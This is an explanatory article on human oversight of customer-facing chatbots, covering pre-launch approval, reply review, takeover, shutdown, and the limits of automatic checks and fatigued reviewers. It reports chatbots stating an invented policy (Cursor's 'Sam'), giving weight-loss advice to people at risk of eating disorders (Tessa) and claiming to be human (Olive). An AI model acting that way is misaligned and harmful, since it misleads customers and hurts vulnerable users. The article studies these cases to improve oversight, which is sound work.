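# Human oversight of customer-facing chatbots through approval, conversation review, takeover and shutdown

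## How customer-facing chatbots work and where people can control them

A customer-facing chatbot is software that talks with an organisation's customers, by text or voice, in the organisation's name. Banks, shops, airlines, charities and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions that staff would otherwise handle, and some now let the software carry out small tasks such as replacing a bank card. Human oversight of these chatbots means the ways people decide what the software may tell customers, check what it has told them, step into a conversation, or turn the software off.

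A Canadian case shows why organisations need human oversight of their chatbots. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for customers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Its reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a settlement.

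British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The correct page elsewhere on the site did not help the airline, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars, made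 up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees.

The Air Canada decision does not establish that a language model invented the policy, though commentators often retell the case that way. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, still calls the policy "fabricated". Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* cites an airline spokesperson as saying it was built before generative AI was available. *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, suggests that the chatbot may have sent pre-scripted replies in response to keywords. If so, a person wrote the misleading sentence, and a colleague who knew the fare rules could have caught the error by reading it once. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care but did not say what care would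 have been enough.

Small-claims decisions rarely settle the law, but another court has reasoned similarly. In June 2026 a German court treated Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, as Google's own statements and refused to excuse them because users could follow the source links, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). Mondaq's legal commentary *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* gives banks a more direct warning. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the bank will waive a fee, the customer may have a claim for having relied on the answer, even if the chatbot had no authority to waive anything. The bank may also have to find out who else received the same answer.

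### A message through a scripted chatbot

A scripted chatbot can send only replies written in advance, so the software only selects which one to send. The simplest kind follows a decision tree or looks for keywords, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). If a bank's customer types "Do I pay a fee if I take out cash abroad?", a chatbot that looks for keywords finds "cash" next to "abroad" and sends the paragraph on foreign withdrawals.

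Other scripted chatbots use a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort messages into categories. *RV4Chatbot* (2024) explains how this works in Dialogflow, a Google product. Developers define "intents", meaning things a customer might want, and give each a name and some example sentences. Dialogflow trains a model on these examples. For each message, the model finds the closest intent and assigns a confidence score. It can also pick out details such as a country or a date. Each intent has its own prepared answers.

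The nearest intent may still be far from what the customer meant. Developers therefore set a threshold score that an intent must exceed before the chatbot sends the matching reply. Otherwise, the customer gets a default message, typically a request to rephrase. The threshold is hard to set because scores from different products are not equivalent. In one of the tests in *A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (2020), the performance of Rasa, an open-source toolkit, held steady for thresholds between 0 and 0.8, while that of IBM Watson, Dialogflow and LUIS fell as the threshold rose. A bank that switched products but kept its old threshold could change how often customers get the wrong reply, even if it left the text of the replies unchanged.

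For the remaining steps, *Rasa* (2017) describes software that predicts its next action from a predefined list, carries it out, and keeps a running record of the details collected, the earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. The wording of every reply is fixed before the conversation begins, so somebody could have read it in advance, and no program has to judge it before it goes out. Our customer can still receive a wrong answer if the classifier picks the paragraph about card payments when the question concerned cash, or if it picks the right paragraph but that paragraph is out of date.

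### A message through a generative chatbot

That stops being true once a language model composes the reply during the conversation. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) traces how service chatbots moved from chains of separate components to models that go from question to answer in one step and need little task-specific training data. A generative chatbot can handle a question about cash withdrawals that nobody at the bank foresaw, but it also sends the customer sentences that nobody at the bank has seen.

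*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's support chatbot, which handles millions of conversations a month in 11 languages. Programs first check each message for safety problems and translate it. A large language model then plans the response. It can call tools that fetch help articles or the customer's booking, select a refund or cancellation option, or pass the customer to a person, with at most three rounds of planning and tool use. A second, smaller model writes the reply from a structured package of facts, sources and permitted actions, and it cannot choose a different action or start a transfer to staff. Before the reply is sent, further programs check it for format, references to sources outside the package, unsupported actions and risky phrasing. The system logs each step separately, so engineers can tell whether a bad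 reply came from the planning, the tools or the writing.

Airbnb's previous system used one model both to decide what to do and to write its replies. Zhao and colleagues give an example of how this can fail, in which the model writes that an agent can help when the software has not decided to bring one in.

This process took a median of 4.8 seconds per turn across 4,155 live turns in March 2026. The final checks and displaying the reply account for about 0.7 seconds of that. The company requires nine in ten turns to finish within 10 seconds, and if a person had to read every draft before it was sent, the chatbot would almost immediately fail to meet that requirement.

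Most generated replies therefore reach the customer after only automatic checks, which catch some kinds of error much better than others. On about 1,000 past turns that Airbnb ran through both systems, the old one referred to invalid actions in 2.14% of cases and the new one in none, because in the new system ordinary program code compares each action's identifier with a list of permitted ones. On the same kind of replayed traffic, classifiers flagged about 1.2% of responses from each system for a possible false promise, though a flag does not prove that the promise was false. Code cannot check for false promises against a list, because whether a sentence leads a customer to expect money that will never arrive depends on what the sentence means.

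Developers respond by moving the strictest rules out of the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service system in which program code enforces the limits on clarifying questions and the rules for handing customers to staff, while the language model selects from the evidence within those limits. To control the wording of replies, developers usually have another model check the draft. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports tests in which such checks identified invented content with an accuracy above 95%. That is good, but overall accuracy does not show what share of replies with invented content the checks missed. That share depends on how many such replies the test contained and how many of the errors were misses rather than false alarms.

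### Chatbots that also act

Both kinds of chatbot can take actions as well as send messages. In Rasa's 2017 design, an "action" could already be a message to the customer or any function a developer had written. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a later example at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The first version of its card-delivery chatbot could only look up help articles and pass customers to staff. Later versions check the courier's tracking data, ask about the address, and order a replacement card themselves.

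Here the software also changes a record in the bank's systems, after choosing a response and before wording it. Nubank's engineers designed this step expecting the model to make mistakes sometimes. A language model may repeat a request when the first attempt seems to have failed, so every action has to be safe to repeat. Otherwise, a repeated request for a card could produce two cards. The chatbot may confirm an outcome only after the bank's system has reported success. The bank also logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call. Gupta and colleagues add that the chatbots make no irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits, and that a single mistake in an action can cost a bank a significant sum.

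Nubank's chatbot also has features of both types. Staff write reply templates for common situations, and the model adapts and condenses them. A person may have approved the template, but the customer reads the model's version, so for the purposes of control this is a generative chatbot.

### Four moments at which a person can intervene

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of software agents built on language models, identifies three common arrangements for human oversight: approval before an action, review after it, and triggers that halt the agent and call a person when, for example, an operation is irreversible or confidence is low. For chatbots, it helps to separate approval of the chatbot before launch from approval of each draft while a customer waits, because the two jobs are very different. This makes four points at which people can exercise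 oversight.

| Moment | What a person can do | Name of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Examine the prepared replies or the whole system, and refuse them | Pre-use approval |
| Before a reply goes out | Read the draft, then release, change or refuse it | Pre-use approval of a single reply |
| During the conversation | Replace the chatbot for the rest of it | Takeover |
| Afterwards | Examine replies that customers have received | Post-use review |

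Approval here means a decision, by a person with authority to refuse, that a specified reply or system may be used. An automatic check that blocks a draft is therefore not approval, and neither is a sign-off by someone who could not have refused. A person can approve a scripted chatbot's replies before launch. A generative chatbot's replies do not exist at that point, so the person can only give system approval, which covers the chatbot's instructions, sources, limits and test results. Such approval can limit a chatbot's release. For example, one development version of Airbnb's system passed its tests for correctness but failed an internal risk test, and the company did not extend it to more customers.

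In a takeover, a person replaces the chatbot partway through a conversation. This usually follows an escalation, in which the chatbot passes the conversation to a person. The customer, the software or a supervisor can trigger an escalation. Nubank's chatbot escalates when its written procedures don't cover a request, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence is low. A supervisor can also watch a conversation and step in without being asked, as with Alibaba's supervised chatbot.

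Post-use review depends on the conversation log, which records the conversation and the software versions and sources that produced it. Review comes too late to stop the reply being reviewed, but it can lead to a correction for the customer who received it and protect later customers. Air Canada noted that it would update its chatbot after this kind of review, which Moffatt, a customer, had done at Moffatt's own expense rather than the airline doing it.

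A shutdown control, or kill switch, stops a chatbot or one of its functions for all customers at once, unlike a takeover, which affects one customer. Staff can use the shutdown control at any time after launch, even while customers are in conversations. Customers then get the fallback, which is the service that remains when the chatbot is off or limited, such as fixed replies or human staff.

The definition of approval does not specify when the decision must be made, and in practice it may not always come before release. Nubank releases new versions to between 1% and 5% of its traffic and watches the results before going further, so a small group of customers uses a version that the bank has not finally decided on. Regulators are also reconsidering whether approval must come first. In July 2026 FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, proposed dropping its general requirement to approve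 certain communications before use. It is disputed whether a decision made after customers have read the words can count as approval.

### The bank example

A hypothetical bank makes the controls easier to compare. Its chatbot holds 200,000 conversations a month and sends seven replies in each. In about 100 of those conversations, or 1 in 2,000, the chatbot makes a harmful misstatement about fees, such as saying that a cash withdrawal abroad is free when the bank charges for it.

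The bank and its figures are invented. Its volume is modest compared with Airbnb's millions of conversations. Its error rate is far below the share of responses that Airbnb's classifiers flagged for possible false promises, but the two are not directly comparable because the bank's figure counts only harmful misstatements about fees.

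## Approving replies that are written in advance

If the bank's chatbot is scripted, approving its replies resembles approving a printed leaflet, except that a program decides which customer gets which paragraph.

### From draft to approved reply

A writer drafts one reply to one customer question, such as whether there is a fee for withdrawing cash abroad. A specialist, in this case someone from the bank's cards department, checks the draft against the current price list. A lawyer or compliance officer checks it for other faults, such as an unintended promise or wording that a customer could reasonably interpret too broadly. Someone with the authority to reject it then signs it off, a step that FINRA's existing rule requires of US brokerage firms for certain communications. The record of the decision should include the exact text, the question it answers, the approver's name, a version number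 and an expiry date.

The version number ties the approval to the reply's exact wording. If an editor later changes "most accounts" to "all accounts", the reply gets a new number and needs a new decision, however small the edit.

The approval lapses on the expiry date unless somebody renews it. If the bank changes its prices every January, a reply about fees should expire on 31 December, and the software should then stop sending it. A reminder alone is weaker, because a busy department can ignore it and the old price stays in use. But with a strict expiry date, customers get the default message until someone renews the reply. With 300 replies that each last a year, the bank would have to renew 25 a month, which takes a little over eight hours at 20 minutes each. If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, as McMillan suggests, a renewal would have given someone a reason to compare its bereavement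 reply with the airline's fare page.

Woebot Health, a US company that made a therapy chatbot called Woebot, says its staff writers composed everything the chatbot could send and clinicians reviewed it (Woebot Health, 2024). The company says the writers had training in methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking therapy that works on patterns of thought. In programmes for clinical use, it also had the lines rated for "treatment fidelity", meaning how closely the whole body of interactions resembled the best evidence-based treatment. The company does not mention expiry dates in its account.

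### What the approver can and cannot know

After this process, the approver knows every sentence the chatbot can send. A lawyer can search the whole collection for the word "free" and read each result. If no reply contains a promise of a refund, the chatbot cannot send one, whatever a customer types. Testing cannot give the same certainty about a generative chatbot.

The approver does not know when the chatbot will send each sentence, because the classifier determines that later, based on messages customers have not yet written.

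Suppose the bank charges nothing for card payments in foreign shops but 3% for cash withdrawals abroad. A writer drafts a reply to the question about shops: "No, we don't charge a fee when you use your card abroad." The cards department and the lawyer both read it next to that question, find it correct and approve it. A customer then types, "Does it cost anything to use my card at a machine in Spain?" The classifier scores her message 0.72 for shop payments and 0.65 for cash withdrawals. Shop payments has the higher score, and it is above the threshold of 0.60, so the chatbot sends the reply about shops. After reading that there is no fee, the customer withdraws 300 euros and pays a fee of 9 euros.

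The approvers could have prevented this without changing the classifier. The reply "Paying in shops abroad with your card is free, but taking out cash abroad costs 3%" would have been right for both questions. It therefore helps to read each draft as if the customer had asked a similar question instead. Replies that open with "yes" or "no" usually fail this test, because their meaning depends on the customer's question, which the approver can only guess.

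The developers could also raise the threshold to 0.75, which would block this reply but also correct replies that scored below 0.75. Or they could have the chatbot ask the customer which of the two closest meanings they intended. Similarly, Woebot told users how it had interpreted their messages and asked whether that was right. Woebot Health says this made even an imperfect conversation feel empathetic.

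A scripted chatbot can misjudge what someone has told it, even when professionals have written its replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version of Woebot for two weeks. Reviewers then counted how often users confirmed that the chatbot had captured their problem. With the scripted version, users confirmed this in 178 of 258 cases, or 69%. People describing their troubles are harder to classify than people asking about fees, so the bank should not expect the same rate. But even if clinicians had reviewed every reply twice, the chatbot could still have misjudged what users said just as often.

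Sending a reply at the wrong moment can matter more than stating the wrong fee in it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, interviewed Lilly Payne, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She typed the word "suicide" to Woebot because she feared that she might one day think about taking her life. The chatbot treated her as a person in immediate danger and offered crisis resources. Few people would object to the text of a crisis message, and its designers may reasonably prefer too many alarms to too few, but Payne had not said that she was in immediate danger. In the trial by Campellone and colleagues, people labelling examples for the crisis classifier were to look for clear intent to cause harm or for recent action. By that definition, Payne's message should not have set off the classifier.

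### Thirty replies and 15,625 conversations

The order of replies creates a further problem for the approver, because the number of possible paths through a conversation multiplies with each step. If the bank's chatbot offered five choices at each of six steps, there would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625 possible paths.

If a chatbot offers five choices at each of six steps, and each choice leads to one fixed reply whatever came before, the approver has only 30 replies to read. That takes half an hour at a minute each. But approving every reply doesn't amount to approving every conversation, because the replies can combine into 15,625 conversations. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. One more choice at every step would add only six replies but raise the number of conversations to 46,656.

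One reply can change the meaning of the next. For example, the writer of the approved reply "That also applies to your credit card" placed it after the instructions for reporting a lost debit card, where it is true. If another path brings a customer to it straight after "Debit card payments in foreign shops are free", she will conclude that credit card payments there are free too, when in fact the bank charges for them. An approver who reads a list of 30 replies sees nothing wrong with either sentence, because both are correct where their writers put them.

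An approver can save time by reading every pair of consecutive replies instead of every path. There are 25 possible pairs between one step and the next, and six steps have five such transitions, so the approver would read 125 pairs, which would take about four hours. This would catch the credit card sentence, but not a contradiction between the first reply and the sixth. Fewer such errors can arise if writers also avoid words that point back to earlier replies, such as "that" and "the same".

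Some scripted conversations run much longer than six steps. Woebot users averaged about 342 exchanges over 12.7 sessions in the two-week trial, or roughly 27 a session. Woebot Health compares the structure of its conversations to a highly complex decision tree. The company rated the whole body of interactions for treatment fidelity, which directs reviewers to more than single lines, but reviewers could only have sampled the routes through a tree of that size.

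### Woolworths' Olive

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has run a digital assistant called Olive since 2018. In February 2026 customers complained that it was talking about its family. One wrote on Reddit that Olive asked for a date of birth and then "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year" (RNZ, 2026).

Many people thought a language model was making this up. Woolworths had expanded Olive in January using Google's Gemini technology, in a partnership with Google Cloud. *Woolworths "Angry Mother" AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (Roche, 2026) presented the episode as a worry about generative AI. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of failures, filed that article under a heading that describes Olive as reportedly "generating" the anecdotes after the Gemini upgrade.

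Woolworths gave a different explanation in a statement quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*. It said that a team member had written some responses about birthdays several years earlier as "a more personal way for Olive to connect with customers", and that it had recently removed them because of customer feedback. eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*, a report from the news agency AFP, has the same account from a spokesperson.

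Woolworths is probably right that Olive's remark about a birth year came from an old script, because a script with a blank for the date would produce such a remark as soon as the customer gave a date of birth. However, this account rests on the company's word, and the analysis from the University of Sydney (2026), which says that Olive runs on a language model, also relies on a spokesperson's comments for the origin of the lines. The explanation does not cover all the complaints, and the origin of the rest remains unknown. One person on X wrote that Olive had claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's "angry voice", which is hard to count as a response about birthdays. The University of Sydney also notes that testing found wrong prices for basic items, which old birthday scripts do not explain.

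If the company is right, script approval failed. The company said that an employee wrote the lines, but not that anyone with the authority to reject them had read them. Even if someone had, the approval had no effective expiry date. A line that passed as a joke in an obviously mechanical assistant may sound like deception in 2026, when customers on the phone can no longer be sure whether the voice is human. With a yearly expiry date, someone would have reviewed the lines again several times. The bank could also let all its approvals expire whenever it replaces the software around the replies. Woolworths replaced some of this software when it expanded Olive in January.

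### Tessa

Olive's lines stayed the same while the system around them changed. The supplier of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, changed what the chatbot could send.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, helped lead the team that built Tessa with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Tessa delivered Body Positive, a prevention programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The version her team tested could send only a limited number of prewritten responses because she thought AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reports that NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, cited a randomised trial with 700 women. Most customer-facing chatbots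 have weaker evidence to support them.

The company Cass operated Tessa for NEDA without charge. In 2022 Cass made what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". It included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose replies that no researcher had written or tested. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa later suggested in the conversation that she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

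The parties disagree about who knew what, as their statements to WYSU show.

| Point in dispute | NEDA and the researchers | Cass |
|---|---|---|
| Did NEDA know about the generative feature? | Thompson: nobody told NEDA, and it would not have approved | Rauws: the change was part of NEDA's contract |
| Who wrote the advice on "healthy" snacks that a user reported in October 2022? | Fitzsimmons-Craft: not her team | Rauws: it was prewritten text, not generated |
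| Did NEDA report a generated answer in early 2023? | Thompson: she does not know which event Rauws means | Rauws: yes, and Cass dealt with it at once |

Cass knew that Tessa could compose replies, because it made the change. NEDA knew by October 2022 that Tessa had sent unsuitable advice, because it passed on the screenshots. Whether NEDA also knew that the chatbot could compose replies depends on the contract, and neither side quoted it. Thompson told TheWrap (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*) that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", which contradicts Rauws. Even if NEDA did report a generated answer in early 2023, it may have mistaken the answer for a badly written script. Fitzsimmons-Craft told the Houston Herald that she did not know how the weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot. The day after the shutdown, Fortune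 (2023) still described Tessa, based on its creator's account, as a program with a limited number of responses.

The trial of 700 women tested a version of Tessa that customers no longer had. The owner of a scripted chatbot can guard against unnoticed changes with ordinary program code that compares each outgoing message with the list of approved texts and blocks any that doesn't match. Such a check would have blocked Tessa's first generated sentence. But Cass ran the software, and a supplier that adds a feature without telling its client can also switch off a check without telling it. The client therefore needs to run the check itself, or at least receive a copy of everything the chatbot sends.

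If Rauws is right that the snack advice was prewritten, somebody had added it to the collection, so checking replies against that collection would not have caught it. Whoever approves the replies therefore has to control the approved list, and the list as a whole needs a version number. The next section covers the different methods needed to approve changes to a chatbot that is meant to compose its replies.

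### Woebot

Woebot, which came closest to the process described above, is the one that closed. Its maker announced by email that it would retire the app on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Woebot had been available since 2017. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its "breakthrough device" designation to one of the company's products, a treatment for postpartum depression.

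The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing the app. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that this had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given developers no guidance on how to test products based on language models. Darcy argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025). The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee discussed generative AI in mental health devices on 6 November 2025, four months after the app closed.

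These are a founder's reasons for closing her own product, and other pressures may have contributed. Taken at face value, they show that a company can review every sentence internally and still face the full cost of a regulator's approval. They are not evidence that Woebot's replies were unsafe or that users had tired of them. Darcy kept the company going with a team of nine, working on something new that would avoid the FDA.

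### A language model that only chooses

Almost two years before it retired the app, Woebot Health described a way to combine the two kinds of chatbot (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023, *AI at Woebot Health*). A language model interprets the customer's message, but the customer receives only text that a person has written. A separate program first screens the message for signs of danger. The language model then assigns the message to one category from a given list, further code checks the model's output, and the chatbot sends the human-written text for that category.

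The mixed design is still a scripted chatbot by the definitions used here, with a language model as its classifier. Nubank's chatbot is different because its model rewords the templates. If the mixed design's model invents a category, the code can reject it. If a customer tricks the model with a cleverly worded message, the worst result is an approved reply that doesn't fit the conversation.

Gallagher and Srinivasan overstate the benefit when they say that the design mitigates "any risk that would stem from unexpected model outputs". A wrong category is also an unexpected output, and it leads to the same error as the reply about foreign shops.

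A better classifier should make such errors rarer. In a preview of the trial's results, Woebot Health reported that one algorithm based on a language model was about twice as accurate as its usual classifier at identifying a user's problem. In the full results from Campellone and colleagues, users confirmed that the generative version had captured their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But the generative version also wrote its own replies, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the model only chose among fixed ones. The trial was too small for firm conclusions about differences between the groups, and Woebot Health funded it and employed the people who ran it.

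Scripting may reduce a chatbot's naturalness less than one would expect. Satisfaction averaged 24 in the scripted group and 23.5 in the generative group on the same questionnaire, and only 34% of people with the scripted version correctly identified which version they had. However, *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, a 2024 study of therapy chatbots, found that participants saw a language model's replies as more empathetic and engaging than those of a rule-based chatbot. The study also tested language models that researchers had trained or instructed to follow experts' scripts, and these did better than both. They still composed their own sentences, so an approver could not have read the replies beforehand. Neither experiment tested the mixed design.

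Limited coverage is the larger drawback, because even a language model that interprets a question correctly cannot answer it if nobody has written the reply. The bank's chatbot sends seven replies in each of its 200,000 monthly conversations. Suppose approved text exists for 95% of customers' messages. If the gaps fall at random, about 70% of conversations (0.95⁷) will have an approved reply to all seven messages. In the other 30%, some 60,000 conversations a month, the chatbot has to ask the customer to rephrase or transfer them to staff at least once. Raising coverage to 99% would cut that to about 13,600 conversations, but the bank would have to write, approve and renew replies to increasingly rare questions. Each new category also adds another similar option that the classifier could mistake for the right one.

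In return, the bank can predict what its chatbot will say. Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 replies composed by the generative version of Woebot and found no breach of its safety rules. But one reply told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much can mean having a good time and creating memories. No clinician would have approved that sentence for a therapy chatbot, even though it broke no rule. The bank's chatbot also sends more than 600 times as many replies in a month as the review covered.

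The bank can choose differently for each subject. It could restrict replies about fees to approved text, because a wrong sentence costs customers money and the questions are few enough to list. It could let a language model write the replies to questions about how to use the app, because there are many such questions and slight errors are mostly harmless. The approver would then be unable to read those replies before launch.

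## Approving a chatbot whose replies are not written in advance

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing computer code, found that it kept logging them out when they switched computers. One of them contacted customer support and got an email from "Sam", a chatbot, which said that Cursor was meant for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". eWeek quotes this line from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, had no such policy. It blamed a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that a model has made up, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Fortune describes a wave of cancellations, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* says only that the episode "reportedly" led to some.

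Nobody at Anysphere had approved Sam's sentence, because Sam wrote it only when a customer asked about the logouts. PYMNTS calls this kind of error "confabulation", in which a system fills a gap with something that sounds like a real policy. A customer cannot tell that the policy is invented, because it arrives through the same channel as the real ones.

Sam answered by email, so a person would have had time to read the draft before it went out, but might not have stopped it. A support worker who had heard about the logouts all morning and had no explanation for them might have assumed that Sam was describing a new, unannounced rule. To catch the error, the approver would have needed to check the draft against a separate source for Cursor's login policy.

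The alternative to having a person approve each reply is to approve the system that composes them.

### A person approves every reply

At seven replies per conversation, the bank's chatbot sends 1.4 million replies a month. If an approver spends 15 seconds on each, the work takes about 5,800 hours. At 160 hours a month per person, the bank would need about 36 full-time approvers.

A reviewer can read about 60 words in fifteen seconds. That leaves no time to open the price list, so these 36 people could catch a rude or garbled reply, but they would catch a wrong fee only if they already knew the right one. With a minute per reply, the bank would need about 146 people, and more at busy times.

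For some chatbots, the delay is a smaller problem than the cost. Airbnb's time limit rules out a human approver, but not every company promises replies that fast. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot at T-Tech that customers use more like a messaging app. T-Tech allows up to 90 seconds for 95% of the chatbot's replies. An approver could check a reply in that time if one were free.

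The best evidence on people who work with suggested replies comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave workers an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, but at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant proposed replies during a chat, and the worker could send, edit or ignore them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers, while the most skilled and experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

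A gain of 15% means that 87 people can do the work of 100. That is welcome, but a bank that buys a chatbot usually hopes for much more, which it cannot get while a person handles every reply. The study is mildly encouraging about scrutiny, since workers followed only about 38% of the suggestions and were clearly not sending whatever appeared on the screen. However, these workers were holding the conversations themselves. Someone who approves drafts from dozens of strangers' conversations knows less about each customer and has less reason to care. The economists also measured how many problems workers resolved, not how many wrong suggestions they let through. The small fall in quality among the best workers may mean that they sometimes accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written.

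Koko, a US non-profit whose users give each other emotional support online, tested a system in which GPT-3 drafted replies and volunteers approved each one before it was sent, editing it if they wished. Its co-founder Rob Morris described the experiment on Twitter in January 2023. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages this way. They rated these messages higher than those volunteers had written alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko nevertheless withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Critics objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without proper consent, which Morris disputed.

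A person had approved every one of those messages, but the people who received them cared who had written the words as well as whether they were suitable. Customers who ask about a withdrawal fee probably care less about who wrote the reply. The episode is weak evidence on oversight because ratings and response times do not show how many bad drafts the volunteers stopped. Replies took well under a minute, so some volunteers may have barely read the drafts.

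### Why approvers stop looking

If each of the bank's 100 harmful conversations contains one harmful reply, then one in 14,000 replies is harmful. Each of the 36 approvers would read about 39,000 replies a month. Fewer than three of these would be harmful, and the approver should send the rest.

People are bad at this kind of task. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as luggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The bank's harmful replies are 140 times rarer than that. Searching images for tools is different from reading replies about fees, so the 30% figure does not apply to the bank, but there is little reason to think that readers would become more alert as errors became rarer.

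People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps and ask the user for permission along the way, now have similar trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research showing that after many requests these users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also tend to agree with a machine's answer when they see it before forming their own, and they mistake fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy. The same can happen to someone approving a chatbot's drafts, because the drafts are nearly always fluent and the approver always reads them before forming an answer.

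The approver's knowledge may also fade over time. Mitchell and colleagues take up the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. A bank employee who used to answer fee questions all day knows the exceptions, but after two years of approving the chatbot's replies, she may know only what it usually writes.

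The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and much of its recent evidence concerns programmers who oversee coding software while trying to finish their own work. It does not estimate how many wrong customer-service replies a tired approver would release. It also argues that tests before launch cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do, which weakens the case for relying on such tests instead of approving each reply. It recommends designs that slow people down at important moments, rotation between tasks, and training in the signs of fatigue.

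The bank can apply this by asking approvers for fewer and better decisions. If only replies about fees needed approval, and these were 5% of the total, approvers would read 70,000 replies a month instead of 1.4 million. At a full minute each, this would take seven people. If all the harmful replies were among them, one in 700 would be harmful, and each approver would see about 14 a month. The software could show the relevant line of the price list before the draft, so that the approver already has an answer in mind. The bank could also include drafts it knows are wrong, block them from reaching customers, and count how many the approvers catch. Without this count, it would not know how much protection the approvers provide.

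The weak point is the program that picks out the replies about fees. If it misses one, no person sees the reply at all.

### What a system approval covers

For the other 95% of replies, the bank has to rely on system approval. The table uses T-Tech's chatbot as an example of what an approver signs. The chatbot answers questions about referral programmes, which pay customers a bonus for inviting friends. The T-Tech entries come from Stoianov and colleagues, and the last column gives suggestions for the invented bank.

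| Part of the system | T-Tech's chatbot | What the bank's approver could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.6-27B, with further training by T-Tech | An exact version, with no automatic upgrades |
| Instructions | Service instructions and rules, such as not telling an invited friend what the inviter earns | The full text, including "state a fee only if the price list contains it" |
| Knowledge sources | 12 files, about 47,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | The price list and account terms, each with an expiry date |
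| Topics | Referral programmes only | Accounts and cards, but no loans or investments |
| Actions | Seven tools that look things up and change nothing | Look up a fee or block a card, but pay no refunds |
| Test results | 500 past conversations, then expert review of live ones | Results for fee questions, separate from the rest |
| Release stages | 10% of eligible traffic for nine days, then 45% for eight days | 1%, then 10%, then all customers, with a named person who decides at each step |

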